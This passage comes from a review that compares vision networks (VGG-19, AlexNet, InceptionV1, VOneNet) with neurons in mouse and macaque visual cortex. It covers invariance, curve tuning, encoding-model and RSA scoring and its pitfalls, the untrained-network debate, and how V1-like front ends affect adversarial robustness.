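They also changed the starting images, the measure of diversity, the search algorithm, and the twin's initial weights and architecture, but the varied images for each neuron stayed similar. This rules out many incidental features of the method as the cause. Only one of the changes replaced the architecture, so these checks are a weaker test of whether convolutional networks in general share a bias.

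The responses of the mice are better evidence, because a pattern that existed only in the twin should not excite real neurons. The bipartite images did excite them, far more than the fully shiftable images from the same twin. Electrode recordings from V1 gave similar results to calcium imaging, which makes it unlikely that the imaging had mixed the signals of neighbouring cells. Eye movements did not explain the pattern. The concern that a result might exist only in the twin now applies mainly to the boundary tests, which Ding and colleagues did not repeat in animals.

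### Invariance across connected pairs

The same study offers a rare test of Hubel and Wiesel's pooling proposal. It uses MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 neurons in one mouse with an electron-microscope reconstruction of their connections.

That mouse had watched videos, so Ding and colleagues needed an extra step to find the varied images that drive its neurons. They trained a twin on the videos, used it to predict responses to still photographs, and fitted a second network to those predictions. In three other mice, the diversity indices from this indirect method correlated at only 0.46 with those from the usual method, although the synthesised images still drove the neurons well.

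They traced connections from 19 neurons to 570 others, which gave 706 connected pairs. As controls, they used 18,162 pairs in which the first neuron's axon (its outgoing fibre) passed within 5 micrometres of the second neuron's dendrites (its receiving branches), close enough to connect, but formed no synapse with them.

The receiving neuron's diversity index was on average 0.16 higher than the sending neuron's in the connected pairs, and 0.14 higher in the control pairs. Most of the rise is therefore unrelated to the connections and occurs because the 19 sending neurons were less invariant than the neurons around them. Connected and control pairs differ by only about 0.02, on a scale where ideal simple and complex cells are 1 apart. The published paper gives a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, whereas the 2025 preprint gave one below 0.0001 for the same two averages. The receiving neurons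 as a group were also no more invariant than the unconnected controls.

Sending neurons with lower diversity indices also tended to form more synapses for each millimetre that their axons ran alongside other neurons' dendrites. The rank correlation was −0.49, but the sample was only 19 neurons.

Hubel and Wiesel's proposal implies that a complex cell's inputs should be less invariant than the cell itself and should prefer similar patterns. The wiring data fit both expectations, since connected neurons also had more similar preferred images than the control pairs did. But the proposal's central claim is that several simple cells with staggered positions feed the same complex cell. The 706 connected pairs are spread over 570 receiving neurons, so at least three quarters of those neurons have only one known input, and it is not yet possible to tell whether the inputs to a single cell complement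 one another. Ding and colleagues expect to examine this as the reconstruction becomes more complete. For now, the result is a small average tendency among neurons in the same layers of V1, which is consistent with pooling but does not demonstrate it.

### How close is the match with the network units?

The network finding came five years before the cortical one, and Ding and colleagues compare the two only in their discussion, where they suggest that bipartite invariance with a frequency bias may be common to biological and artificial vision. The preprint's abstract went further, reporting that similar patterns "strongly activate certain units in artificial neural networks" and suggesting that universal representations govern both systems. The published abstract leaves this out. In both versions, the support for the link is a citation of Schubert and colleagues, and the results include no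 experiment on the network units.

The network detectors and the mouse neurons both have receptive fields whose two sides prefer different spatial frequencies, but their invariances seem to differ. In the network, both sides appear to be tolerant, as each detector combines a general response to fine patterns with a general response to coarse ones, and neither response depends much on orientation. In the mouse neurons, only the finer side tolerates shifts, and the coarser side requires one particular pattern. When Ding and colleagues let both sides shift, which is closer to the network's design, the predicted response fell by almost a third.

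The units and neurons may also differ in how they respond to the finer side. Mouse neurons responded less to textures chosen for other neurons, even though most of those textures were presumably fine too, but the network's fine group responded to fine synthetic patterns at every orientation tested. These comparisons are indirect because the two groups of researchers used different images and measures. A direct test would be to run the mouse study's search on the fifteen detectors and see whether the formula with one fixed part describes them. Until someone does that, the frequency difference suggests a similarity, but the units and neurons may compute different things.

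### Curve detectors

For curves, researchers have tested network units with the same images that physiologists showed to monkeys, though not in the same network.

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in several neighbouring layers, and in 2020 researchers examined ten in the fifth layer in detail. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and together they cover nearly all orientations. They respond to curves with a wide range of radii, largely regardless of brightness, colour and texture. Some drawn curves produced responses 24 standard deviations above a unit's average. The units also respond weakly to straight edges, which are curves with an infinite radius.

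For one unit, the researchers labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the unit's responses. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for about 55 per cent of its total activation across the image collection. Much of the rest came from weak responses to images the researchers had not labelled as curves, although some of these contained faint curves on closer inspection. The unit therefore detects curves well when it responds strongly, but its weak responses are less informative.

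Researchers usually compare curve detectors in networks with neurons in visual area V4, many of which respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for units like these in AlexNet. They used 362 images from an earlier study of macaque V4, consisting of 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations each.

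Their first criterion was how well a standard model of V4 neurons fitted a unit's responses. The model assigns each point on a shape's outline a value that depends on its curvature $c$ and its angular position $a$ around the shape's centre:

$$g(c,a)=k\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

The preferred curvature is $\mu_c$ and the preferred position is $\mu_a$. The widths $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ set how selective the unit is, and $k$ sets the overall strength of the response. Fit quality is the correlation between the model's predictions and the unit's responses to the 362 images.

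The other criterion was translation invariance. A unit scores close to 1 if its relative responses to the different shapes stay the same when the shapes move, even if the responses become weaker overall. By contrast, the phase invariance of a complex cell and the mouse study's measure both require the response to stay strong.

Among centred shapes, one unit in AlexNet's second layer preferred those with a sharp point at the upper left, and its responses fitted the V4 model with a correlation of 0.78. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87 per cent of the maximum, but its preferences had almost no correlation with the original ones. A test of response strength alone would make the unit look tolerant of position, even though it prefers different shapes in different places. Its responses to photographs suggested that it responds to lines at one orientation,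 which the pointed shapes happen to contain.

### AlexNet against V4

Many units in AlexNet fitted the curvature model about as well as V4 neurons did. The best-fitting of the 109 V4 neurons had a correlation of 0.80 with the model, slightly higher than any unit's. When Pospisil and colleagues corrected for the variability of neural responses, V4's median fit rose above that of every layer in the network.

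Translation invariance increased much more with depth. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had median scores close to or above the median for 39 V4 neurons. Training was essential for both properties. In a copy with random weights, only 14 per cent of units had a curvature fit above 0.5, and translation invariance fell even more. As with VGG-19, the architecture alone cannot explain the difference.

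The unit closest to the ideal on both measures was in the seventh layer, with a curvature fit of 0.77 and a translation invariance score of 0.91. It responded most strongly to photographs of starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears. Among the ten most V4-like units in that layer, the best photograph produced on average four to five times the response of the best simple shape. Pospisil and colleagues think such units combine outline with colour, texture and other cues to an object's category. They consider units in the third to fifth layers better models of V4. One of those responds to the lower borders of pale objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. V4 neurons may also prefer certain categories, though, since nobody had tested them with such a large and varied set of photographs.

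Pospisil and colleagues also matched each V4 neuron directly to its most similar AlexNet unit. On responses left out of the fitting, the unit was the better predictor for 53 neurons and the curvature model for 56, but most of the differences were not significant. The two mostly explained the same part of a neuron's response. After the part explained by the curvature model was removed, the best units' median correlation with the remainder was only 0.29. AlexNet units therefore resemble V4 neurons largely in their curvature tuning, and even the best unit leaves much of a typical neuron's behaviour unexplained.

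These results do not transfer directly to InceptionV1's curve detectors. Tests of those units varied the orientation and radius of single curves, whereas the V4 criteria concern where a curve lies on a closed outline and whether the preference persists when the shape moves. A unit could be an excellent curve detector and still fail the V4 criteria, much as AlexNet's second-layer unit did. Curve selectivity isn't unique to V4 either, since Tang and colleagues found neurons in macaque V1 that prefer curves and corners. Determining which cortical area the InceptionV1 units resemble more would require showing them the same shapes at several positions and comparing them with neurons from both areas.

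## Predicting recorded neurons from network features

Pospisil and colleagues had to choose curvature as the property to measure before they could compare AlexNet with V4. Predicting neurons' responses doesn't require choosing a property in advance. Researchers show a network the same photographs that an animal or a person saw, then test how well the network's responses predict the recorded ones. Many claims that a network resembles the brain are based on these prediction scores. But the scores describe a whole layer, so a high score is weaker evidence about individual units than it may seem.

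### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts a neuron's response to an image from a network layer's response to the same image. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, fitted such models for more than 600 networks, using eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Run each image through the network and list the responses of every unit in one layer as a vector $z$.
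2. On a training set of images, find the weights $w$ and constant $b$ for which $\hat y=w\cdot z+b$ comes closest to the neuron's recorded response $y$.
3. Use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to images left out of the fit, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

A layer often has many more units than there are training images. The weights could then reproduce the training responses exactly and still fail on new images. Ridge regression guards against this by penalising large weights:

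$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_i\,(y_i-w\cdot z_i-b)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Researchers choose the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, by testing several values on held-back parts of the training set.

Even a perfect model would make errors, because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next. The best score that this variability allows is the noise ceiling, and Gokce and colleagues correct their correlations for it. Another common score is the fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEV:

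$$\text{FEV}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}-\sigma^2}{V-\sigma^2}$$

Here MSE is the model's average squared error, $V$ is the total variance of the neuron's responses, and $\sigma^2$ is the part of that variance that comes from differences between repeats. If $V$ is 10, $\sigma^2$ is 6 and the error is 8, the model explains a fifth of the total variance but half of the explainable variance.

### Representational similarity analysis

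Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, needs no fitted weights. It compares two systems by which images produce similar responses in each. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$, the usual measure of dissimilarity in the network is

$$D_{ij}=1-\operatorname{corr}(z_i,z_j)$$

where the correlation runs across units. The same calculation across recorded neurons gives a second table of dissimilarities. The RSA score is the rank correlation between the two tables, so it is high when the pairs that differ most in the network also differ most in the brain. A set of 720 images gives 258,840 pairs.

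RSA doesn't pair units with neurons, so the two systems can have different numbers of elements. Researchers often estimate a noise ceiling by correlating each person's table with the average table of the other people in the study. This gives a lower bound on the ceiling, because the average of a few noisy tables is still noisy.

### What a weighted sum can hide

An encoding model can predict a complex cell well even if every unit in the layer resembles a simple cell. For example, if the layer includes four rectified filters with phases 90 degrees apart, the model can weight them equally to produce a nearly phase-invariant response. It can also take a weighted sum of one channel's responses at several neighbouring positions, so Hubel and Wiesel's pooling happens in the encoding model rather than in the network.

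If every unit in a layer responds equally to all phases, no weighted sum of those units can recover the phase, so accurate prediction of a simple cell is evidence that the layer preserves phase. Accurate prediction of a complex cell is poor evidence that any unit discards phase, because a weighted sum of phase-sensitive units can also be insensitive to phase.

Ridge regression has a more general blind spot. Let $Q$ be a rotation of the layer's response space, and replace the responses $z$ with $Qz$, so that each new "unit" is a mixture of the old ones. The weights $Qw$ then give the same predictions at the same cost:

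$$(Qw)\cdot(Qz)=w\cdot z,\qquad \lVert Qw\rVert=\lVert w\rVert$$

A layer of clean Gabor-like units therefore gets exactly the same ridge score as a rotated layer in which every unit is a mixture of them. The two layers also get the same RSA score if RSA measures dissimilarity by Euclidean distance, because rotation preserves distances.

Functional MRI adds another sum before any modelling, because it measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. If a voxel contained only simple cells, with their phases spread evenly, their total response to a drifting grating would be constant. Scores based on voxels therefore cannot show whether a network has the right mix of simple and complex cells.

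### VGG-19 and macaque V1

Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) wrote the standard reference for single neurons in V1, *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*. They recorded from two awake macaques that viewed 1,450 photographs and four sets of synthetic textures made from them. Each image covered 2 degrees of visual angle and appeared for 60 milliseconds. They isolated 262 neurons and analysed the 166 for which the stimulus accounted for at least 15 per cent of the variance in responses.

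They fitted a separate encoding model for each of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers and passed the weighted sum through an exponential to keep the predicted firing rate positive. They also fitted several models that did not use VGG-19.

| Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| One linear filter with an output nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31% |
| One-layer network fitted to the neurons | 34.5% |
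| Gabor filters plus energy-model terms | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network fitted to the neurons | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer (conv3_1) | 51.6% |

In VGG-19, the fifth layer predicted V1 best, and the score fell steadily in later layers. If V1 and the network's first layer were both sets of Gabor filters, the first layer should have predicted V1 best.

Conv3_1 predicted the neurons best partly because of the size of its receptive fields. VGG-19's filters are three pixels wide, so at the scale used in the study a first-layer unit's receptive field spans less than a tenth of a degree. A conv3_1 unit's spans 0.68 degrees, roughly the same as the recorded neurons'. When Cadena and colleagues rescaled the images, the best layer shifted towards the one whose receptive fields now matched the neurons' in size. Conv3_1 at the original scale still gave the best result overall, but an earlier layer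 with smaller images came close.

Depth also seems to matter, since the one-layer network fitted to the neurons explained only about a third of the variance, even though it could learn its own filters. Cadena and colleagues concluded that V1 is several nonlinear steps away from the image. But the number of steps depends on the model. Their three-layer fitted network did nearly as well as VGG-19, and *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) describes two-layer models of V1 in mice and monkeys.

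The Gabor filters and energy terms of the textbook account explained 29 percentage points more than a single linear filter did, and VGG-19 added only another six. VGG-19's gain was statistically reliable but unrelated to how simple or complex a neuron was or how sharply it was tuned to orientation. Cadena and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the Gabor model lacks something common to most V1 cells, such as normalisation by the activity of other neurons.

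The VGG-19 model left nearly half of the explainable variance unexplained. A shortage of recordings is unlikely to be the reason, because the model did equally well with a fifth of the training images. More probably, a weighted sum of conv3_1 units cannot capture some of what V1 neurons compute.

This work also led Cadena and colleagues to look for phase-invariant units in VGG-19. They reasoned that layers that predicted many complex cells well should themselves contain some invariance. The prediction scores alone couldn't show this, because the encoding model could have produced the invariance by summing units. Their later tests of single units showed that much of it was already in the network.

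### Classification accuracy and V1

Networks that classify photographs more accurately tend to predict V1 responses better, but the relationship is weaker than in later visual areas. Gokce and colleagues correlated the classification accuracy of ImageNet-trained networks with their prediction scores in three sets of macaque recordings.

| Images shown to the monkeys | V1 | V2 | V4 | Inferotemporal cortex |
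|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures and matched noise | 0.38 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Computer-drawn objects on photographs | – | – | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Photographs of objects | 0.62 | – | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The last row is the fairest comparison between areas, because the same two monkeys saw the same photographs throughout. Accuracy accounts for about 38 per cent of the differences between networks' scores in V1, and about 67 per cent in inferotemporal cortex. The V1 figure of 0.38 is less reliable because it comes from a dataset of only 135 images, with 14 left for testing. Brain-Score, a widely used public leaderboard for models of the visual system, distributes the data, but small differences between networks on a V1 benchmark of this size deserve little weight.

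The correlations also span networks trained on as few as 565 images and as many as 1.4 million, so much of their strength may come from the gap between barely trained and well-trained networks. With more training, prediction scores rose and then levelled off in all eight datasets, and the differences between architectures shrank. Making a network larger helped less than giving it more images.

The score also depends heavily on how researchers map network features to recorded neurons. The number of recorded responses used to fit the weights had the largest effect of the factors that Gokce and colleagues varied. A more flexible mapping, which learns which image locations to use, raised the average score on the object photographs from 0.80 to 0.85. Two studies can therefore report different scores for the same features.

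For early areas, a network's training task may matter more than its accuracy on that task. Gokce and colleagues further trained a ResNet-152 on images altered to fool it (adversarial training). The retrained network predicted the electrode recordings better than the standard version did, and it performed best relative to other models on datasets dominated by early visual areas.

### The decline in inferotemporal cortex

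Two studies from 2025 report that the most accurate networks have become worse models of the brain, but both concern later visual areas. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examined how well networks predict neurons in inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. Among the best-predicting networks on Brain-Score, scores rose with accuracy until networks classified about 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, and then fell. A second set of recordings showed a similar reversal across hundreds of networks. EVA-02, which surpassed human accuracy in 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

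Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used a narrower measure. For each pair of object categories, such as cars and faces, they found the direction in a network's responses that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction shows how strongly the responses favour one category over the other. They did the same for neurons from V4 and inferotemporal cortex, and correlated the positions image by image. The correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between 43 networks and the monkeys. More accurate networks matched the monkeys less closely, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and match. Adversarial training did not improve the match.

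These results are hard to reconcile with the strong positive correlations that Gokce and colleagues found in inferotemporal cortex, but the studies differ in several ways. Gokce and colleagues included many networks with low accuracy, a range in which everyone agrees that higher accuracy helps. They also chose the best layer for each brain area, whereas Qian and colleagues always used the layer just before classification. Gokce and colleagues still found a positive correlation of 0.67 among ImageNet networks with at least 40 per cent accuracy, but many of these networks fall below the 70 per cent turning point.

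Current evidence suggests that training networks on object recognition makes them modestly better models of V1, but that the improvement then levels off. Neither of the 2025 studies tested V1, so they are not evidence that accurate networks have become worse models of it.

### Do untrained networks predict V1 better?

If a network's accuracy is only weakly related to how well it models V1, training might matter little for modeling V1. Convolution, rectification and pooling do some of what V1 does, even with random weights. Truzzi and Cusack (2020) and Kazemian and colleagues (2025) reported that untrained networks can rival trained ones as models of visual cortex.

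In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (April 2026) reported that an untrained network matched V1 clearly better than its trained version. The network had three convolutional layers, and the trained version had learned to classify images of 32 by 32 pixels. Leutenegger used RSA to compare both versions with functional MRI recordings of three people who had viewed 720 photographs of objects. The untrained network scored 0.053 at V1 and the trained one 0.022.

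There was already reason for caution, because the networks had processed the photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, seven times the width of their training images, and the two versions scored almost the same at 32 pixels. Each photograph's average brightness alone also scored 0.054, so matching the untrained network did not require any edge filters.

In November, Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced the advantage to a step in preparing the data. Suppose that some voxels respond strongly to every image and others weakly. Each image's response pattern is then a shared profile $p$ plus a part of its own, $s_i$. If the parts $s_i$ are unrelated to $p$ and to one another, the usual RSA dissimilarity is

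$$D_{ij}=1-g_i\,g_j$$

where $g_i$ is the correlation between image $i$'s pattern and the shared profile. Two images with $g=0.9$ have a dissimilarity of 0.19, and two with $g=0.5$ have a dissimilarity of 0.75. The images in both pairs are equally unrelated in content, but RSA ranks the first pair as much more alike. Subtracting the shared profile removes the illusion, since every dissimilarity then becomes 1.

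The profile remains in the data only under some ways of normalising the voxels. The table gives the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's under three conventions. It includes a second dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed photographs of everyday scenes.

| Normalisation of each voxel | Object photographs | Natural scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
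| Across all trials in the experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The April paper normalised across all trials, which should remove a profile shared by the whole experiment. But each person had seen all 720 photographs in a single session, and that session had its own profile. In the second dataset, the images were spread over 30 sessions, so the same normalisation worked as intended. Before loading the unnormalised natural-scene data, Leutenegger predicted that the advantage of untrained networks would appear there, and it did in all eight people.

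The shared profile favours the untrained network because a similar effect dominates that network's responses. In the natural-scene comparison, the dissimilarities expected from the shared profile alone correlated at 0.56 with those of the untrained network and at 0.21 with those of the trained one. When Leutenegger removed the shared profile from both the brain data and the networks, the untrained network went from leading by 0.116 to trailing by 0.009.

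An encoding model avoids the problem because its constant $b$ absorbs any response a voxel gives to every image. With ridge regression, the trained network predicted responses better than the untrained one in both datasets at every level of spatial detail tested, and in all 8 people in the natural-scene data. This agrees with the random-weight control on VGG-19, where training clearly changed the invariance of single units.

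However, the trained network's win is not very impressive, because a baseline with just two maps, one of brightness and one of local contrast, beat every network under ridge regression in both datasets. With each map reduced to a 4-by-4 grid, the baseline used 32 numbers per image, while each network used 512. For natural scenes, the baseline's predictions had a median correlation of 0.417 with the voxel responses, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. Under RSA, the networks reached only 10 to 15 per cent of the lower bound of the noise ceiling in the natural-scene data. Ranking networks this far below the ceiling gives only weak evidence about whether learned edge filters resemble those in V1.

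In the reanalysis, the untrained network still scored higher than the trained one on the object photographs with Euclidean distance, which a shared profile does not affect. Leutenegger could not explain why. The ridge tests used only the small networks, although the trained versions of six larger ImageNet architectures also scored higher in RSA on natural scenes under the standard normalisation. Leutenegger did not reanalyse the earlier reports by other groups, so their results may or may not have the same cause.

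### Testing whether a score can find the right model

A model-recovery test checks a scoring method on data whose source is known. Researchers generate artificial responses from one model, add realistic noise, then score all the candidate models on those responses as if they were experimental data. If the method works, the model that generated the data should get the best score.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran this test with 20 image networks and a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. They first fitted a linear transformation of each network's features to 4.5 million human choices, and set the noise so that the simulated choices were as variable as real ones. They then generated data from each network and fitted all 20 networks to those data from scratch. The method identified the network that had generated the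 data more often as the amount of data grew, but its success rate levelled off below 80 per cent, even with millions of choices. Guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time.

The mistakes were systematic, and some networks repeatedly scored best on data that other networks had generated. Fitting changes the geometry of a network's features, which can make the wrong network look right. Features that still vary along many independent directions after the fit also affected the errors. Comparing the networks without fitting weights would avoid these distortions, but unfitted networks predict human choices less well.

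This test used human judgments, and a fit to V1 neurons could be more or less reliable. Avitan and Golan also review tests that use a network's activations in place of recorded neurons. In one, Han and colleagues used encoding models to identify the network, and they succeeded for most but not all networks when the correct architecture was among the candidates. Those activations had no noise, so identification should be harder with real recordings. Schütt and colleagues tested RSA without fitted weights on realistic, noisy data, and it did well at telling cortical areas apart.

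Comparing models with real neurons can at best identify the closest model among those tested, since none of them is the brain itself. Large differences in prediction accuracy, such as the one between a linear filter and the Gabor model in macaque V1, are fairly safe to interpret, but differences of a few points between two deep networks are much less safe.

### Matching single units to single neurons

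A stricter test matches each neuron to only one unit. The researcher correlates the neuron's responses with those of every candidate unit and keeps the best match. In a large network, a unit can match well by chance. With 100 images and 10,000 unrelated units, for example, the best correlation would be nearly 0.4. The researcher must therefore choose the unit using one set of images and score it using another.

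Pospisil and colleagues took this precaution when comparing AlexNet units with V4 neurons. The best units predicted the neurons' responses about as well as the curvature model did, a respectable result for units that had not been fitted to the neurons.

Cadena and colleagues' encoding models give indirect evidence on whether single channels match single V1 neurons. The model for each neuron had 25,600 weights, one for each of conv3_1's 256 channels at 100 positions. Unlike plain ridge regression, the fit included penalties that favoured using few units and few channels, so it depended on how the layer divides its features among units. If one channel behaved like the neuron, most of the weight should have been on that channel. Instead, the 20 most heavily weighted channels held 82 per cent of the total squared weight on average. Noise in the recordings could have spread the weight somewhat,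 but the result gives little support to one-to-one matches in that layer.

The model needed the penalties to predict well. Without any, it explained only 33 per cent of the explainable variance instead of 52. No single penalty was crucial, though, and dropping the one that favoured few units lowered the score only to 49 per cent. The score fell more, to 45.5 per cent, when Cadena and colleagues forced all the channels feeding a neuron to share the same pattern of positions. That is about the same as the Gabor model's score. The best predictions therefore seem to need different channels at different positions, which no single channel at one position can provide.

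## Building cortex-like filters into networks

A network's resemblance to V1 may not affect how well it recognises objects. Researchers can test this by building cortex-like filters into a network and measuring what changes. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They had already found that, among 30 image networks, those that better predicted recordings from V1 tended to remain more accurate under weak adversarial attacks (r = 0.85). An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels very slightly, in whichever direction most increases the network's error. People usually can't see the change, but it can make an ordinary network misclassify almost every image.

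The correlation doesn't show that V1-like features make a network robust, because some other difference in design or training could produce both. Dapello and colleagues therefore built VOneNet, a network whose first stage is a model of V1.

### The parts of VOneNet

VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed front end, the VOneBlock. Training adjusts only the layers after it.

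The front end begins with Gabor filters in 512 channels. Each filter covers 25 by 25 pixels of a single colour channel and moves across the image in steps of four pixels. Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' orientations and stripe spacings at random from published distributions for macaque V1, and the proportions of their Gaussian windows from Ringach's data. They drew the phases uniformly from the whole cycle, ignoring the clusters Ringach had found. The filters vary much more in size than those an ordinary network learns, which in ResNet-50 must fit within 7 by 7 pixels.

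Half the channels are rectified simple cells, and the other half are complex cells that output the square root of the energy model.

The last stage adds noise. Across repeated showings of an image, the variance of a V1 neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean. VOneNet imitates this by replacing each response $r$ with

$$r'=r+\sqrt{r}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Before this step, the front end rescales its responses to match the average spike count of V1 neurons in 25 milliseconds, which is only 0.324. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, so it is larger than the signal. The noise stays on during both training and testing.

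### Effects on accuracy and robustness

Dapello and colleagues trained a VOneNet based on ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They tested it on unaltered photographs, on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as blur, fog and random noise, and under six weak adversarial attacks. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Network | Attacks | Corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
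| ResNet-50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
| VOneNet | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |

VOneNet was almost as robust to these attacks as a network trained specifically to resist them, and it lost much less accuracy on unaltered images. The gain on corrupted images averaged only 1.2 percentage points. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) call such improvements small in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*. The effect also varied widely with the type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 47 to 63 per cent on pixelated images but fell from 44 to 30 per cent on foggy ones.

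The protection against attacks disappears as the attacks get stronger. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) trained a slightly modified VOneNet in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. When an attack could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, the network classified 30.4 per cent of images correctly, compared with 0.4 per cent for ResNet-50. With four levels, its accuracy was 1.2 per cent, and with 16 it was zero.

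The front end also made the network rely more on shape relative to texture. Piper and colleagues tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The modified VOneNet favoured shape 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 18.8 per cent for ResNet-50.

### Removing one component at a time

Dapello and colleagues trained six altered versions of VOneNet to find out which parts of the front end mattered. The table gives each version's change in accuracy from the full model, in percentage points. "High-frequency" filters are those that prefer more than two stripes per degree of visual angle.

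| Alteration | Attacks | Corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor parameters drawn evenly from the same range | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Simple cells in place of complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Complex cells in place of simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

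Noise accounts for most of VOneNet's robustness to attacks. Without it, the model's accuracy under attack was about 20 per cent, only four points above ResNet-50's. But when Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, that network gained less than half as much robustness as VOneNet did. Combining the noise and the filters had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

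Random noise can also make a network look more robust than it is, because an attacker who works from a single noisy run gets a poor estimate of which pixels to change. Dapello and colleagues therefore averaged over ten runs at each step of an attack. Averaging over 128 runs and taking larger steps reduced accuracy under one attack only from 29 to 26 per cent. When they switched the noise off after training, VOneNet kept more than half of its gain in robustness, so most of the benefit came from what the later layers learned while the noise was on.

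Replacing all the complex cells with simple cells slightly improved recognition of unaltered images, so a network with several trained layers doesn't need built-in complex cells to classify photographs. The later layers can combine simple cells of different phases if that helps. A network with only complex cells in its front end still reached about 70 per cent accuracy, so the exact phase at each position evidently isn't essential either. However, neighbouring complex cells overlap and together preserve some information about phase.

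### Gabor layers that can still learn

A less drastic change is to require the filters to be Gabor functions but let training choose their parameters. In *GaborNet*, Alekseev and Bobe (2019) did this for the first layer of several networks. With this layer, AlexNet classified 56.0 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 56.7 per cent for the standard version. On a set of 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, a smaller network with a Gabor layer reached 79.2 per cent accuracy after 90 passes through the training images, while the ordinary version reached 72.6 per cent.

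Alekseev and Bobe suggest that Gabor layers help less on ImageNet because its images contain fewer Gabor-like features. Another possible explanation is that ImageNet has enough photographs for an ordinary layer to learn good edge filters, so supplying them in advance helps little.

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to three early layers with Gabor layers in four types of network. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points, usually downwards. Under attacks that could change each pixel by up to eight levels, a VGG-16 network's accuracy rose from 23.6 to 30.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, but other networks gained almost nothing.

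Weak attacks may explain part of these gains. For the standard AlexNet, accuracy rose from 4.8 to 5.4 per cent when Pérez and colleagues doubled the permitted change from 8 to 16 levels. The larger limit allows every image that the smaller one does, so a thorough attack would have been at least as effective.

Pérez and colleagues' explanation for the robustness does not depend on biology. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a layer $f$ limits how much a change in its input can change its output:

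$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

Gabor layers usually had smaller constants than ordinary ones, so they amplified small disturbances less. Later layers can still amplify what the first one passes on, so this is only part of an explanation. To lower the constant further, Pérez and colleagues added a training penalty that narrows the Gaussian window. In the limit, the filter shrinks to a single pixel. The penalty pushes the filters away from the shape of a V1 receptive field, yet robustness improved slightly in most networks.

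Gabor filters were sufficient for the first stage of a good image classifier, as they were in Leterme and colleagues' rebuilt networks. But the experiments with VOneNet and Gabor layers don't show how an ordinary network uses the Gabor-like units it learns, or whether it uses them as the brain does, because the later layers in each experiment learned to work with whatever filters the researchers gave them. To test whether an ordinary network relies on its own units, researchers would have to disable or alter those units after training.

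### Complex cells and object categories

In *Simulated Complex Cells Contribute to Object Recognition Through Representational Untangling*, first published online in December 2025, Slapik and Shouval (2026) asked whether complex cells make it easier to separate images of different objects. Their model has four fixed, untrained stages: light receptors, centre-surround cells like those of the thalamus, simple cells, and complex cells that follow the energy model. The simple and complex cells cover eight orientations at every pixel.

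They ran handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and photographs from CIFAR-10 through the model. At each stage they trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted responses, on 10,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others, repeating this 30 times with different images. On the photographs, the classifier was right about 35 per cent of the time when it used complex cells and about 30 per cent when it used any earlier stage, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Adding the simple cells back made no difference for photographs but helped with digits, where the exact position of a stroke is more informative.

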